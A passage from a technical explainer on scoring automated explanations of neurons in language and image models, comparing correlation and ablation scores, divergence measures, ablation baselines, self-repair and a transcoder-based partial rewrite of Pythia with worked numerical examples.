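Attention carries information forward, so an activation on "cup" can affect the model's predictions several words later. The comparison includes those later predictions too.

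For the kitchen neuron, with the explanation "units of measurement", the divergences on four tokens might be:

| Token | Simulated activations | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| milk | 0 | 0 |
| mile | 0.007 | 0 |
| dawn | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The score is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. The simulated activations changed the output a fifth as much as mean ablation did.

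A score of 1 means that the model's predictions didn't change at all. A score of 0 means that the simulated activations change the output as much as the mean does, so the explanation is no better than a constant. A negative score means that they change it more than the mean does. The simulated activation is worse than the mean on "mile", but the large gain on "cup" outweighs this. If the excerpts contained six such uses of "mile" instead of one, the divergences would add up to 0.043 in the first column and 0.040 in the second, and the score would be about −0.08.

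The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much the neuron matters overall. Divergences a thousand times smaller would also give 0.8.

### Fitting the predictions to the neuron's range

OpenAI converts every neuron's activations to the same 0–10 scale. According to *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining large language models"), a set of Chinese notes that reproduces passages of the OpenAI paper, 10 stands for the highest activation observed for the neuron, and negative activations count as 0.

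Suppose the kitchen neuron's real activation on "cup" is 1.8 and the simulator predicts level 9. If every predicted level is five times the real activation, the correlation is 1. But replacing 1.8 with 9 in the model would give later layers a signal five times too strong. The ablation score could then fall below 0 even though the explanation is right.

To prevent this, *大语言模型的解释* reports, OpenAI gives the predictions the same average as the real activations and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) equal to the real one times the correlation. In symbols, each prediction *p* becomes c × p + d, with

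c = r × σₐ / σₚ and d = ā − c × p̄

Here *r* is the correlation between the real and predicted activations, σₐ and σₚ are their standard deviations, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages. Among linear rescalings, this choice of *c* and *d* minimizes the squared error between the real and rescaled activations.

The factor *r* pulls unreliable predictions towards the mean. In the earlier example, the neuron fires on one token out of ten with an activation of 1, and the simulator predicts 1 on that token and on one other. The correlation is 0.67 and the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, so *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 0. The researchers would therefore put an activation of 0.5 into the model on both tokens. This halves the error from the false positive, but it also halves the correct activation.

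If the correlation is 0, *c* is 0 and every prediction becomes the mean, so the simulated run is identical to mean ablation and the ablation score is exactly 0. If the correlation is −1, *c* is negative, and the formula turns a perfectly backwards prediction into a perfect one. An ablation score is therefore hard to interpret without the sign of the correlation.

Rescaling also gives the simulated neuron information that the explanation doesn't contain. A reader can't tell from "kitchen measures" whether the neuron's activation on "cup" is 1.8 or 18. OpenAI fits the scale to the real activations on the scoring excerpts, so an ablation score measures how well an explanation preserves the output after this fitting.

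### The two scores on GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues found a clear relationship, on average, between correlation and ablation scores. But an explanation with a correlation score of 0.9 still had a fairly low ablation score on average, according to the passages in *大语言模型的解释*:

| Scoring excerpts | Average ablation score at a correlation of 0.9 | Output change relative to mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
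| Top-and-random | 0.6 | 40% |
| Random only | 0.3 | 70% |

Even for these explanations, which score high by OpenAI's standard, replacing the neuron with its simulation on random text disturbed the model more than two-thirds as much as replacing it with a constant. Most of OpenAI's explanations did far worse, with ablation scores very close to 0 on random excerpts (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*).

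A correlation of 0.9 leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variation in the neuron's activations unexplained. For small changes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the error in the activation. If the neuron mattered equally on every token, the simulated activations should change the output about 19% as much as mean ablation does, giving an ablation score of about 0.81. The reported average scores are well below that.

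One possible reason is that the simulator's errors fall on tokens where the neuron has more influence than usual. Another is that the neuron's effect on the output levels off at large activations. Mean ablation makes its biggest errors on the neuron's strongest activations, and if the output change there grows more slowly than the square of the error, many smaller errors elsewhere count for more. In an earlier example, a simulator that missed five weak activations still had a correlation of 0.98, but its ablation score would be much lower if those activations had a real effect on the model.

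Bills and colleagues concluded that correlation doesn't seem to capture all the flaws that ablation scoring reveals. A high correlation score shows that an explanation tracks the neuron's activations, but it doesn't reliably show that the simulated neuron could replace the real one.

The ablation score also misses some of the same errors as the correlation score, because both use the same simulator and excerpts. For example, if "2001" doesn't appear in the scoring excerpts, the false explanation "year 2000 and 2001" can get a perfect score on both tests.

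### Why correlation became the main score

Despite the gap between the scores, Bills and colleagues used correlation for the rest of their paper because it was much simpler to compute. One normal run of the subject model on an excerpt gives the real activations of all 307,200 neurons, while an ablation run tests only one neuron. With ten excerpts per neuron and two ablations per excerpt, scoring every neuron in GPT-2 XL would have added more than six million runs to a procedure that OpenAI already described as "quite compute intensive".

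OpenAI did run ablation scoring. Atkinson and Feucht at one point call it "proposed but not used", which is true of the main results in OpenAI's paper. But the paper's contribution statement credits Jeff Wu with building the ablation infrastructure and running the first scoring experiments, and Dan Mossing with running the final ones.

OpenAI also looked for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that are easier to explain than single neurons. The method starts with a random direction, has GPT-4 explain it, and simulates its activations. It then holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the direction's weights to raise the correlation between its real and simulated activations. GPT-4 then explains the new direction, and the cycle repeats.

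In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random correlation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report these results only as correlation scores. An ablation test would be especially useful here because the method changes the direction itself to raise the score. It could produce directions whose activations are easy to predict roughly, but whose remaining prediction errors substantially affect the model's output, as seems to happen with many high-scoring neurons.

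### The same test on images

Oikarinen and Weng adapted both scores to image classifiers. They used them to test Linear Explanations, their method of describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. One neuron's explanation begins:

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

This ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Methods that use only the pictures that activate it most miss the dogs, while a weighted sum can include both.

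The simulator is a SigLIP model, which scores how well a picture matches a text. Two parameters convert this score into a probability that the concept is present. Oikarinen and Weng set these parameters using ImageNet's labels, so that the probabilities would resemble human judgements. To get the simulated activation, each concept's probability is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. If SigLIP gives a picture a 90% chance of containing a ski, 10% for a sled and 0% for a snowmobile, the three terms above give a simulated activation of 2.60 × 0.9 + 1.97 × 0.1 = 2.54. If a method describes a neuron with a single phrase, that phrase gets a weight of 1.

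Two more parameters, again *c* and *d*, convert the sum into the neuron's real range. OpenAI calculated these from the correlation, but Oikarinen and Weng searched for the values that gave the highest ablation score on one set of pictures, then computed the final score on another. The second set contained 10,000 ImageNet pictures chosen without regard to the neuron's activations, so the test corresponds to OpenAI's random-only setting.

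They also replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the change in cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For each picture, they took the size of the change, ignoring whether the loss went up or down:

ablation score = 1 − Σ|loss with simulated activation − normal loss| / Σ|loss with mean activation − normal loss|

Suppose the classifier normally gives a picture of a cat an 80% probability of being a cat. Replacing the neuron's activation with the simulated one lowers this to 78%, and replacing it with the mean lowers it to 72%. The loss rises by ln(0.80/0.78) = 0.025 in the first case and ln(0.80/0.72) = 0.105 in the second, so the score on this picture alone is 1 − 0.025/0.105 = 0.76. This measure requires labelled pictures and ignores probability that moves from one wrong class to another.

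### Five explanation methods, two scores

Oikarinen and Weng compared two versions of Linear Explanations with three earlier methods. One version chooses concepts using the dataset's labels, and the other uses a different SigLIP model from the simulator. The earlier methods are Network Dissection, which compares a neuron's activations with pictures whose regions people have labelled; MILAN, which trains a network to describe the pictures that activate a neuron most; and CLIP-Dissect, which picks a concept using an image-and-text model.

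The table gives averages over all neurons in the last block of layers in ResNet-50:

| Method | Correlation score | Ablation score, searched scale | Ablation score, OpenAI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.377 | 0.0727 | 0.0602 |
| Linear Explanations (labels) | 0.292 | 0.0433 | 0.0334 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.0215 | 0.0187 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.0165 | 0.0118 |
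| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.0137 | 0.0092 |

All three columns rank the methods in the same order. Two random orderings of five methods would agree completely less than 1% of the time, so correlation was a good guide to which method would score best on the ablation test, which takes more computation. Oikarinen and Weng report correlation scores for four other image models but ablation scores only for ResNet-50, so this agreement has been shown in only one part of one model.

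The best method's ablation score is 0.0727, more than three times that of CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method. But this score means that replacing a neuron with its simulated activations still changed the loss about 93% as much as replacing it with its mean activation. For all the methods, the simulated activations are much closer in effect to a constant than to the real neuron.

The last two columns use the same explanations and the same simulator. Searching for the best scale raised the scores by 15% to 49% over OpenAI's formula, so ablation scores from studies that rescale differently aren't directly comparable. The search is slower because it needs 100 passes over the data for each neuron. That takes only a few seconds when the neuron is near the end of the network and the passes can skip the earlier layers. For neurons in earlier layers, Oikarinen and Weng think OpenAI's formula is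 probably the better choice.

### Why a doubled correlation can triple the ablation score

Linear Explanations had twice the correlation score of CLIP-Dissect but more than three times the ablation score. This fits Oikarinen and Weng's finding that, across individual explanations from all the methods, the ablation score rises roughly with the square of the correlation.

A rough calculation shows why. With OpenAI's rescaling, the typical size of the error in a simulated activation is √(1 − r²) times the typical error under mean ablation. For small errors, the change in loss is about proportional to the error. If the neuron matters about equally on every picture, the ablation score should be close to

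1 − √(1 − r²) ≈ r²/2 when *r* is small

For the top three methods in the table, this predicts scores of 0.074, 0.044 and 0.018, compared with 0.060, 0.033 and 0.019 in the last column. It underestimates the scores for Network Dissection and MILAN, probably because it uses average correlations. If one neuron has a correlation of 0.3 and another has −0.1, the square of their average is 0.01, but the average of their squares is 0.05.

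The tripling is about what one would expect from a doubled correlation, and somewhat less than the fourfold increase in its square, so it isn't separate evidence of a larger improvement. The low ablation scores are also less surprising than they look, because simulated activations that correlate at 0.377 with the real ones explain only 14% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

The formula also suggests that the two scores agree partly because of how they are calculated. Both depend on the same simulated activations, and the rescaling sets the ablation score to 0 when the correlation is 0. The ablation test adds information only where some errors affect the output more than others. This seems to make little difference to the averages on ResNet-50, but it may make a large difference for the high-scoring neurons in GPT-2 XL.

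### How fair the comparison was

One advantage Linear Explanations had in this comparison was that its explanations were longer. The SigLIP version used an average of 4.7 weighted concepts per neuron, while the earlier methods gave one unweighted description. Some of the gain may therefore reflect how much an explanation can express, rather than how well the method finds the right concept.

The other advantage is the family resemblance between the SigLIP model that chose the concepts and the one that simulated the activations, since the two could share a misunderstanding. To check this, Oikarinen and Weng repeated the correlation test with a simulator from the older CLIP family:

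| Method | SigLIP simulator | CLIP simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.377 | 0.296 |
| Linear Explanations (labels) | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 |

The SigLIP version lost the most but remained the best, so the resemblance accounts for only part of its lead. Oikarinen and Weng didn't repeat the ablation test with the CLIP simulator, but the threefold gain would probably have been smaller if they had. The version that uses labels didn't need SigLIP to choose its concepts, and its ablation score was about twice CLIP-Dissect's.

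Oikarinen and Weng think the scores are low overall largely because the neurons have no simple explanation. But a poor explanation or a bad simulator could also produce low scores, and the ablation score is no better than the correlation score for telling these causes apart.

### Few later uses on language models

Few researchers seem to have repeated the single-neuron ablation test on language models. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods for explaining parts of language models. Its table of evaluation methods lists eleven studies that correlate simulated and real activations, but none that put simulated activations back into the model. The table includes the correlation score and human ratings from Bills and colleagues, but not their ablation score.

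Feldhus and Kopf list studies that change a unit's activation and check whether the output shifts as the explanation predicts. These studies differ from replacing a neuron with its simulated activations because they don't use a simulator's token-by-token predictions. Feldhus and Kopf conclude that most automated metrics are still correlational and call for more tests that intervene on the model.

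Cost is probably one reason for this neglect, since even the cheaper correlation score is too expensive for some researchers to use widely. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) scored every neuron in one model this way, using the inexpensive GPT-4o mini to write the explanations, but left out its other models for lack of time and money.

Habit may also explain the reliance on correlation scores. *NeuronScope* treats its correlation score as a measure of an explanation's "faithfulness". *Beyond Top Activations*, which Oikarinen also worked on, compares methods by their correlations with human labels rather than by ablation scores. The main evidence on how correlation and ablation scores relate for single neurons in language models is still OpenAI's 2023 experiment on GPT-2 XL.

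## Measures of output divergence and their weaknesses

An ablation score depends on how researchers measure the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities and what baseline they substitute for the neuron's activation. Bills and colleagues measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and used the neuron's mean activation as the baseline. Other reasonable choices can give the same explanation a very different score.

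### Three measures of change

Suppose a model reads "two cups" and gives "of" a probability of 0.7, "and" a probability of 0.2, and a full stop a probability of 0.1. Replacing the kitchen neuron's real activation with its simulated one changes these to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. *P* denotes the original probabilities and *Q* the new ones.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(P/Q), with each token weighted by its original probability:

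KL(P‖Q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.0227 nats

Reversing the two distributions gives a different value, KL(Q‖P) = 0.0241. KL(P‖Q) also gives little weight to tokens with low original probabilities. If a token becomes a hundred times more likely, rising from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the probability of a nearly certain token falls to compensate, KL(P‖Q) is only 0.0095.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint *M*, which here is (0.65, 0.225, 0.125):

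JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ≈ ½ × 0.0060 + ½ × 0.0057 ≈ 0.0058 nats

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. This limit makes it a poor measure of very large changes. With only two possible tokens, a fall in one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.01 gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.64, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.0001 gives 0.66. The KL divergence for the same two changes doubles from 4.5 to 9.1.

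The change in cross-entropy loss depends only on the token that actually comes next in the text. The loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154, if that token is "of", and falls by 0.405 if it is a full stop. Oikarinen and Weng ignored the sign of each change because rises and falls can cancel in an average.

If "of", "and" and the full stop actually follow "two cups" 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the average rise in loss equals the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), which is 0.0227 here.

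None of the three measures takes meaning into account. Moving 5% of the probability from "mug" to "cup" counts the same as moving it from "mug" to "cow", if "cup" and "cow" started out equally likely.

### Why the two scores tend to agree

For small changes, a short derivation shows how the ablation score relates to the correlation score.

Let *e* be the error in the neuron's activation on one token, and let *s* be the rate at which a possible next token's log-probability changes with that activation. The error then changes that next token's probability by about δ = P × s × e. These changes add up to zero over all possible next tokens, so the first-order terms in the KL divergence cancel and the squared terms remain:

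KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Σ δ²/P = ½ F e², where F = Σ P s²

*F* is the Fisher information. It measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to the neuron's activation. The midpoint *M* is half as far from *P* as *Q* is, so each KL term in the Jensen-Shannon divergence has an error of e/2 instead of e:

JS ≈ ½ F (e/2)² = F e² / 8

In the "two cups" example, the probabilities change by −0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The approximation gives 0.0065, about 11% above the exact value of 0.0058.

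The ablation score divides the average divergence under the simulated activations by the average divergence under mean ablation. The factor of 1/8 cancels, leaving

ablation score ≈ 1 − Σ F (a − â)² / Σ F (a − ā)²

where *a* is the real activation on a token, *â* is the rescaled simulated activation and *ā* is the mean. Without *F*, this would be the ordinary share of variance explained. With *F*, errors count for more on tokens where the output is more sensitive to the neuron.

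Bills and colleagues' formula rescales the simulation by least squares. With this rescaling, if *F* is the same on every token, the share of variance explained equals the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 gives an ablation score of 0.64.

The two scores therefore agree partly by construction, and an ablation score adds information only to the extent that it differs from the squared correlation.

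### When the scores come apart

The largest departures probably come from differences in sensitivity. In the earlier example of a neuron that fires on one token in ten, the simulator makes one correct prediction and one false alarm, and rescaling turns both into 0.5. The ablation score depends on how much the neuron matters on the token with the false alarm:

| Sensitivity on the false-alarm token, relative to the others | Approximate ablation score |
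|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| The same | 0.44 |
| Four times as high | −0.34 |

The correlation is 0.67 in all three cases.

The ablation score also depends on the scale of the inserted activations. If the simulator finds the right token but researchers insert an activation of 2 instead of 1, the correlation is perfect but the ablation score is −0.11.

The derivation also treats each token separately, but in a real run, errors on several tokens can affect the same later prediction. Two equal errors that push that prediction in the same direction produce about four times the divergence of one error, while two that push in opposite directions can cancel out. The squared approximation also fails when errors are large.

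At least one of these things must have happened on GPT-2 XL, because explanations with a correlation of 0.9 had much lower ablation scores on average than the formula predicts. The averages don't show which.

### Large effects on a few tokens

Averaging over tokens can hide a serious error. Suppose a simulated activation lowers the probability of "of" from 0.9 to 0.1 in one place and changes nothing else in 640 tokens. The divergence on that token is about 0.37, but the average is 0.0006. A simulation that caused a barely noticeable divergence of 0.0006 on every token would have the same average.

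*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) offers a remedy that researchers could apply to neurons. It tests circuits, sets of components that researchers believe carry out a particular task. The method replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit, computes the KL divergence between the resulting output and the full model's output on a large sample of inputs, and reports the maximum and several high percentiles. KL divergence suits this purpose better than Jensen-Shannon divergence because it doesn't level off for very large changes.

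The maximum divergence only reveals errors in the sampled tokens. If none of 640 independently chosen tokens shows a large divergence, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of all tokens would. A text of 10,000 tokens could still contain dozens of large errors. The maximum is also less steady than a high percentile. It tends to rise as the sample grows, so it is only comparable between samples of the same size.

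Testing only the inputs that activate a neuron most would be a mistake too. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured the effect on accuracy and loss for every picture. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total effect came from its top-activating pictures:

| Top-activating pictures included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% |
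| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

Each of the top pictures tends to matter more than each of the others, but the others together account for most of the effect. Units that rarely activate, such as the latents of sparse autoencoders, may well have effects concentrated in fewer inputs. A good report would therefore give both an average over ordinary inputs and a measure of the worst cases.

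### Neurons with little influence

The ablation score is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when mean ablation barely changes the output. If mean ablation causes an average divergence of 0.000001 and the simulated activations cause 0.000003, the score is −2. Neither change would matter to anyone using the model, and rounding errors could account for much of the difference.

Random excerpts usually contain no activations for units that rarely activate. Mean ablation then replaces zeros with a number very close to zero, so the score compares two negligible changes.

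Such scores can also distort averages over neurons, because the ablation score has a maximum of 1 but no minimum. If 99 neurons score 0.3 and one scores −30, the average is about zero, while the median is still 0.3.

The simplest remedy is to publish the divergence under mean ablation next to each score, so readers can see whether the neuron affected the output at all. To summarise many neurons, researchers can add up the divergences under simulated activations and divide by the total under mean ablation, which gives almost no weight to neurons with almost no influence. They can also recalculate each score on random selections of the excerpts and discard scores that vary too widely to interpret.

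### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation

Mean ablation is one possible baseline for the ablation score. Researchers can also set the neuron to zero or give it the activation it has on a randomly chosen input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a fourth option, the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

The neuron that fires on one token in ten shows how much the baseline can matter. The total squared error of its rescaled simulation is 0.5. If the model is equally sensitive on every token, the four baselines give:

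| Baseline | Replacement value | Total squared error | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Resampled | 0 or 1, at random | 1.8 on average | 0.72 |
| Optimal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Resampling produces twice the squared error of mean ablation, because the random replacement varies as much as the real activation does. A simulation that gives every token the mean activation would therefore score 0.5 against the resampling baseline, even though it contains no information.

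Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needs, as when the kitchen neuron is inactive on "cup". Spoofing inserts false information, as when the neuron is active on "dawn" and later layers process the word as a kitchen measure. Researchers want to measure only deletion when they test how much a model relies on a component.

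Every constant deletes all of the component's information about the input, so any difference in damage between two constants must come from spoofing. Resampling can't do less damage on average than the best constant, because its average damage is an average over the constants it might insert. Li and Janson find the best constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the damage.

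They compared the methods on GPT-2 small using the indirect object identification task, in which the model should complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went out, and Ann gave a drink to" with "Bob". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as setting the output to zero. By their reasoning, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation was spoofing.

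If the same ratio held for a neuron with an ablation score of 0.8, switching to the optimal baseline would lower the score to 0.39. The real drop is probably smaller because a neuron outputs only one number, while an attention head or MLP block outputs many numbers whose averages may form a combination that the model never produces.

In the small-change approximation, the optimal constant for a neuron is its average activation weighted by sensitivity. If the neuron in the table mattered four times as much on the token where it fires, the optimal constant would be 0.31 instead of 0.1. This constant would do 17% less damage than the mean, and the simulation's score would fall from 0.62 to 0.55.

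The baseline can also change a study's conclusions. Li and Janson examined circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for two tasks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size did 29% and 42% less damage than the manual ones, so the manual circuits looked fairly good. Under the other ablation methods, circuits found by a search algorithm did 70% to 85% less damage with fewer connections, which made the manual circuits look poor.

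No single method does the least damage in every practical comparison. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, overwrote randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of four models. They also tried "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common value. Overwriting half of these neurons in Mistral 7B had the following effect on next-token accuracy:

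| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Most common value | 51% |
| Mean | 50% |
| Zero | 48% |
| Resampled from random or generated text | 18–27% |

In an image model, the first three replacements didn't differ significantly. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss when the researchers overwrote 90% of the neurons. These experiments overwrote huge numbers of neurons at once and mostly resampled from nonsense inputs, so the differences they found are larger than a single-neuron test would show.

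Low damage is also a risky criterion when researchers can choose which components to ablate. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes circuits extracted from small language models in which most weights are zero. The author chose zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, but later suspected that mean ablation would have reflected the original model better. Circuits of about 30 nodes could also perform a nonsense task, predicting "when" after sentences about a woman and "is" after sentences about a man.

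Removing many components in the right combination can apparently produce behaviour that the original model didn't have. A reader commenting on that work proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant components to ablate, aiming to maximise the loss. Overwriting one neuron is much less likely to create new behaviour by accident.

The choice of baseline does not affect how several explanations of one neuron rank, because every score has the same denominator. It matters when researchers compare different neurons or set a pass mark. In those cases, they should fix the baseline in advance and ideally report scores against both the mean, for comparison with earlier work, and the optimal constant.

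### Activations the model never produces

An on-off neuron with a mean activation of 0.1 never has an activation of 0.1, or of 0.5, the value that rescaling inserted in the ten-token example. Later layers were not trained on such values, so their response may be weak evidence of how they use the neuron. This problem can affect both the numerator and the denominator of the ablation score.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show how far ordinary ablations can stray from natural values. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it claimed. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict.

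They express any replacement value *v* for such a neuron as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and *Δ* is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference in its activation between the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the partner's activation.

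If a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, then *m* is 2 and *Δ* is −2, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2. This inserts a signal for "false" twice as strong as the natural one, rather than just removing the signal for "true". If the two activations are 2.1 and 1.9, zero ablation is a dose of −20. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but it can also give large doses to pairs with similar activations.

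One remedy is to use only real activations. Researchers could replace the neuron's activation on each token with its activation on another token that has the same predicted level, and use resample ablation as the baseline. For the neuron that fires on one token in ten, the average squared error is then 1.0 for the replacement and 1.8 for the baseline, so the score is still 0.44 if sensitivity is constant.

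Even a real activation can conflict with the rest of the model's activity. A high value for the kitchen neuron is normal on "cup", but on "mile" other neurons may indicate a road distance. Li and Janson count such contradictions as spoofing. Taking replacements from a closely matched text, such as the same sentence with different names, reduces the problem, but matched texts are hard to construct for a neuron that responds to many kinds of input.

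### Compensation by later layers

An ablation can have little effect either because the component didn't matter or because later parts of the model made up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful.

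*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour after ablations of single attention heads, across the full range of text used in pretraining. The repair was incomplete and noisy, and its strength varied between heads. Part of the repair came from a small set of neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components and have less to erase when one of those components is missing.

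Ahmad and colleagues argue that such opposition is always present. They changed the dose on the main true-or-false neurons in steps and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. Of the 81 later components that the main neurons could affect, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, with 52 moving against the main neurons and 16 moving with them. A line fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at the doses in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

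On this account, ablation removes a signal that other components were already counteracting, rather than switching on a backup system. The evidence is good for this task, but it comes mainly from true-or-false verdicts read from a single token. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads tested on indirect object identification followed the same pattern.

Compensation makes neurons look less important than they are, but it doesn't necessarily distort the ablation score. If later layers cancel 60% of any change in the neuron's contribution, both divergences fall to about 16% of what they would have been, and their ratio stays the same. Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines suggest that later layers may cancel a roughly constant share of each change within the natural range of activations.

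The score does change if later layers compensate more for large errors than for small ones. In an earlier example, the kitchen neuron's average divergence was 0.002 with simulated activations and 0.010 with mean ablation, for a score of 0.8. If compensation halved only the mean-ablation figure, the score would fall to 0.6 with the same explanation and simulator.

Researchers can check for this by replacing the neuron's activation with several values between the real one and the mean, and plotting the change in output. They can also hold later components at their normal activations and measure only the neuron's direct effect. This second test leaves out the neuron's effect through those components, which may be most of its total effect if it is in an early layer.

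Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's list of numbers to a standard size, can also hide the effect of removing parts of a model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that removing most of a model shrank these numbers, and the last normalisation step then amplified what was left. With the scaling factors fixed at their values from the original run, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. The effect should be tiny for one neuron among thousands, but it could matter when researchers replace many units at once.

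### Which predictions changed

Very different changes can have nearly the same divergence. In the "two cups" example, the probability of "of" fell from 0.7 to 0.6, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.0058. If the three probabilities had instead become 0.79, 0.155 and 0.055, the divergence would have been 0.0061. This second change makes "of" more likely instead of less, but both changes would worsen an ablation score by almost the same amount.

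The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each possible next token, so researchers can see how much each token contributes. In the original example, the full stop contributes 43% of the total, "of" 33% and "and" 24%. The full stop contributes most, even though its probability changed half as much as that of "of", because it was less likely to begin with.

Listing the tokens with the largest terms in the divergence, and whether each became more or less likely, would show what kind of error the simulation causes. If the simulated kitchen neuron mostly raises the probability of "of" after words like "mile", the explanation is too broad. If it mostly lowers the probability of "of" after words like "pinch", the explanation is too narrow, or the simulator has failed to apply it.

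## Replacing many units at once

Removing one neuron from a language model usually changes its output very little, so a test of one neuron has to compare two very small changes. To measure how much a model can lose, EleutherAI replaced the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The autoencoder has 131,000 latents, about 50 of which are active on a typical token. When the reconstruction used only the strongest 20% of the active latents, the KL divergence from the original model was of the same order of magnitude as when it used all of them. If a bad explanation led to one of the other 40 or so being set to zero, the model's predictions might not visibly change.

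When researchers replace a whole layer, the errors from its units add up. By the small-change approximation, 100 equal errors cause about 100 times the divergence of one if they push the output in unrelated directions, and about 10,000 times if they all push it in the same direction. But successfully replacing a layer would be far more useful than replacing one unit, because people could then read what each part of the layer responds to.

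### Rewriting a layer of Pythia

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried replacing many units at once in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder to imitate the layer's MLP. The transcoder has 32,768 latents, but on each token it keeps only the 32 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. An automated pipeline then wrote a one-sentence explanation for each latent.

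Next, they replaced the part of the transcoder that computes activations with a simulator, Llama 3 8B. For each prompt and latent, they gave Llama the explanation and the text, and it rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the latent should activate on the last token. As in OpenAI's method, they used the expected rating.

After calibrating these predictions, the researchers kept the 32 largest, multiplied each by its latent's learned output pattern, and passed the sum to the rest of the model. They kept the output patterns as numbers, so the explanations only had to convey when and how strongly each latent activates. They measured next-token loss over 10,000 prompts, which required about 327 million predictions.

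### Quantile normalisation

Llama's raw predictions can't be inserted directly into the model because they aren't on the latent's scale and are almost never exactly zero. If Llama assigns a 95% probability to a rating of 0 and a 5% probability to a rating of 1, the expected rating is 0.05, although the real activation is probably 0. Llama also predicted high activations several orders of magnitude too often. With so many latents rated highly, the 32 that are kept are likely to be the wrong ones.

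Paulo and Belrose corrected the predictions with quantile normalisation, which keeps their order but gives them the same distribution as the real activations. For each latent, they:

1. sorted Llama's predictions on 10,000 prompts, one token per prompt;
2. sorted the latent's real activations on 10 million tokens, which are much cheaper to compute;
3. found what share of the sorted predictions lay below a given prediction;
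4. replaced that prediction with the real activation that had the same share below it.

Suppose a latent activates on kitchen measures, which make up 0.1% of tokens. Only about ten of the 10,000 predictions can then stay above zero:

| Token | Llama's prediction | Rank from the top | After normalisation | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 7.8 | 3rd | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| mile | 7.1 | 8th | 0.9 | 0 |
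| pinch | 5.0 | 40th | 0 | 1.6 |
| dawn | 0.4 | 6,000th | 0 | 0 |

Normalisation removes most of the false alarms, but it can't change the order of the predictions. The false alarm on "mile" therefore remains, and the correct prediction on "pinch" becomes zero. Paulo and Belrose found the same trade-off across the transcoder. Normalisation greatly raised specificity, the share of inactive latents that the simulator correctly marks as inactive. It also greatly lowered sensitivity, or recall, the share of active latents that the simulator correctly marks as active.

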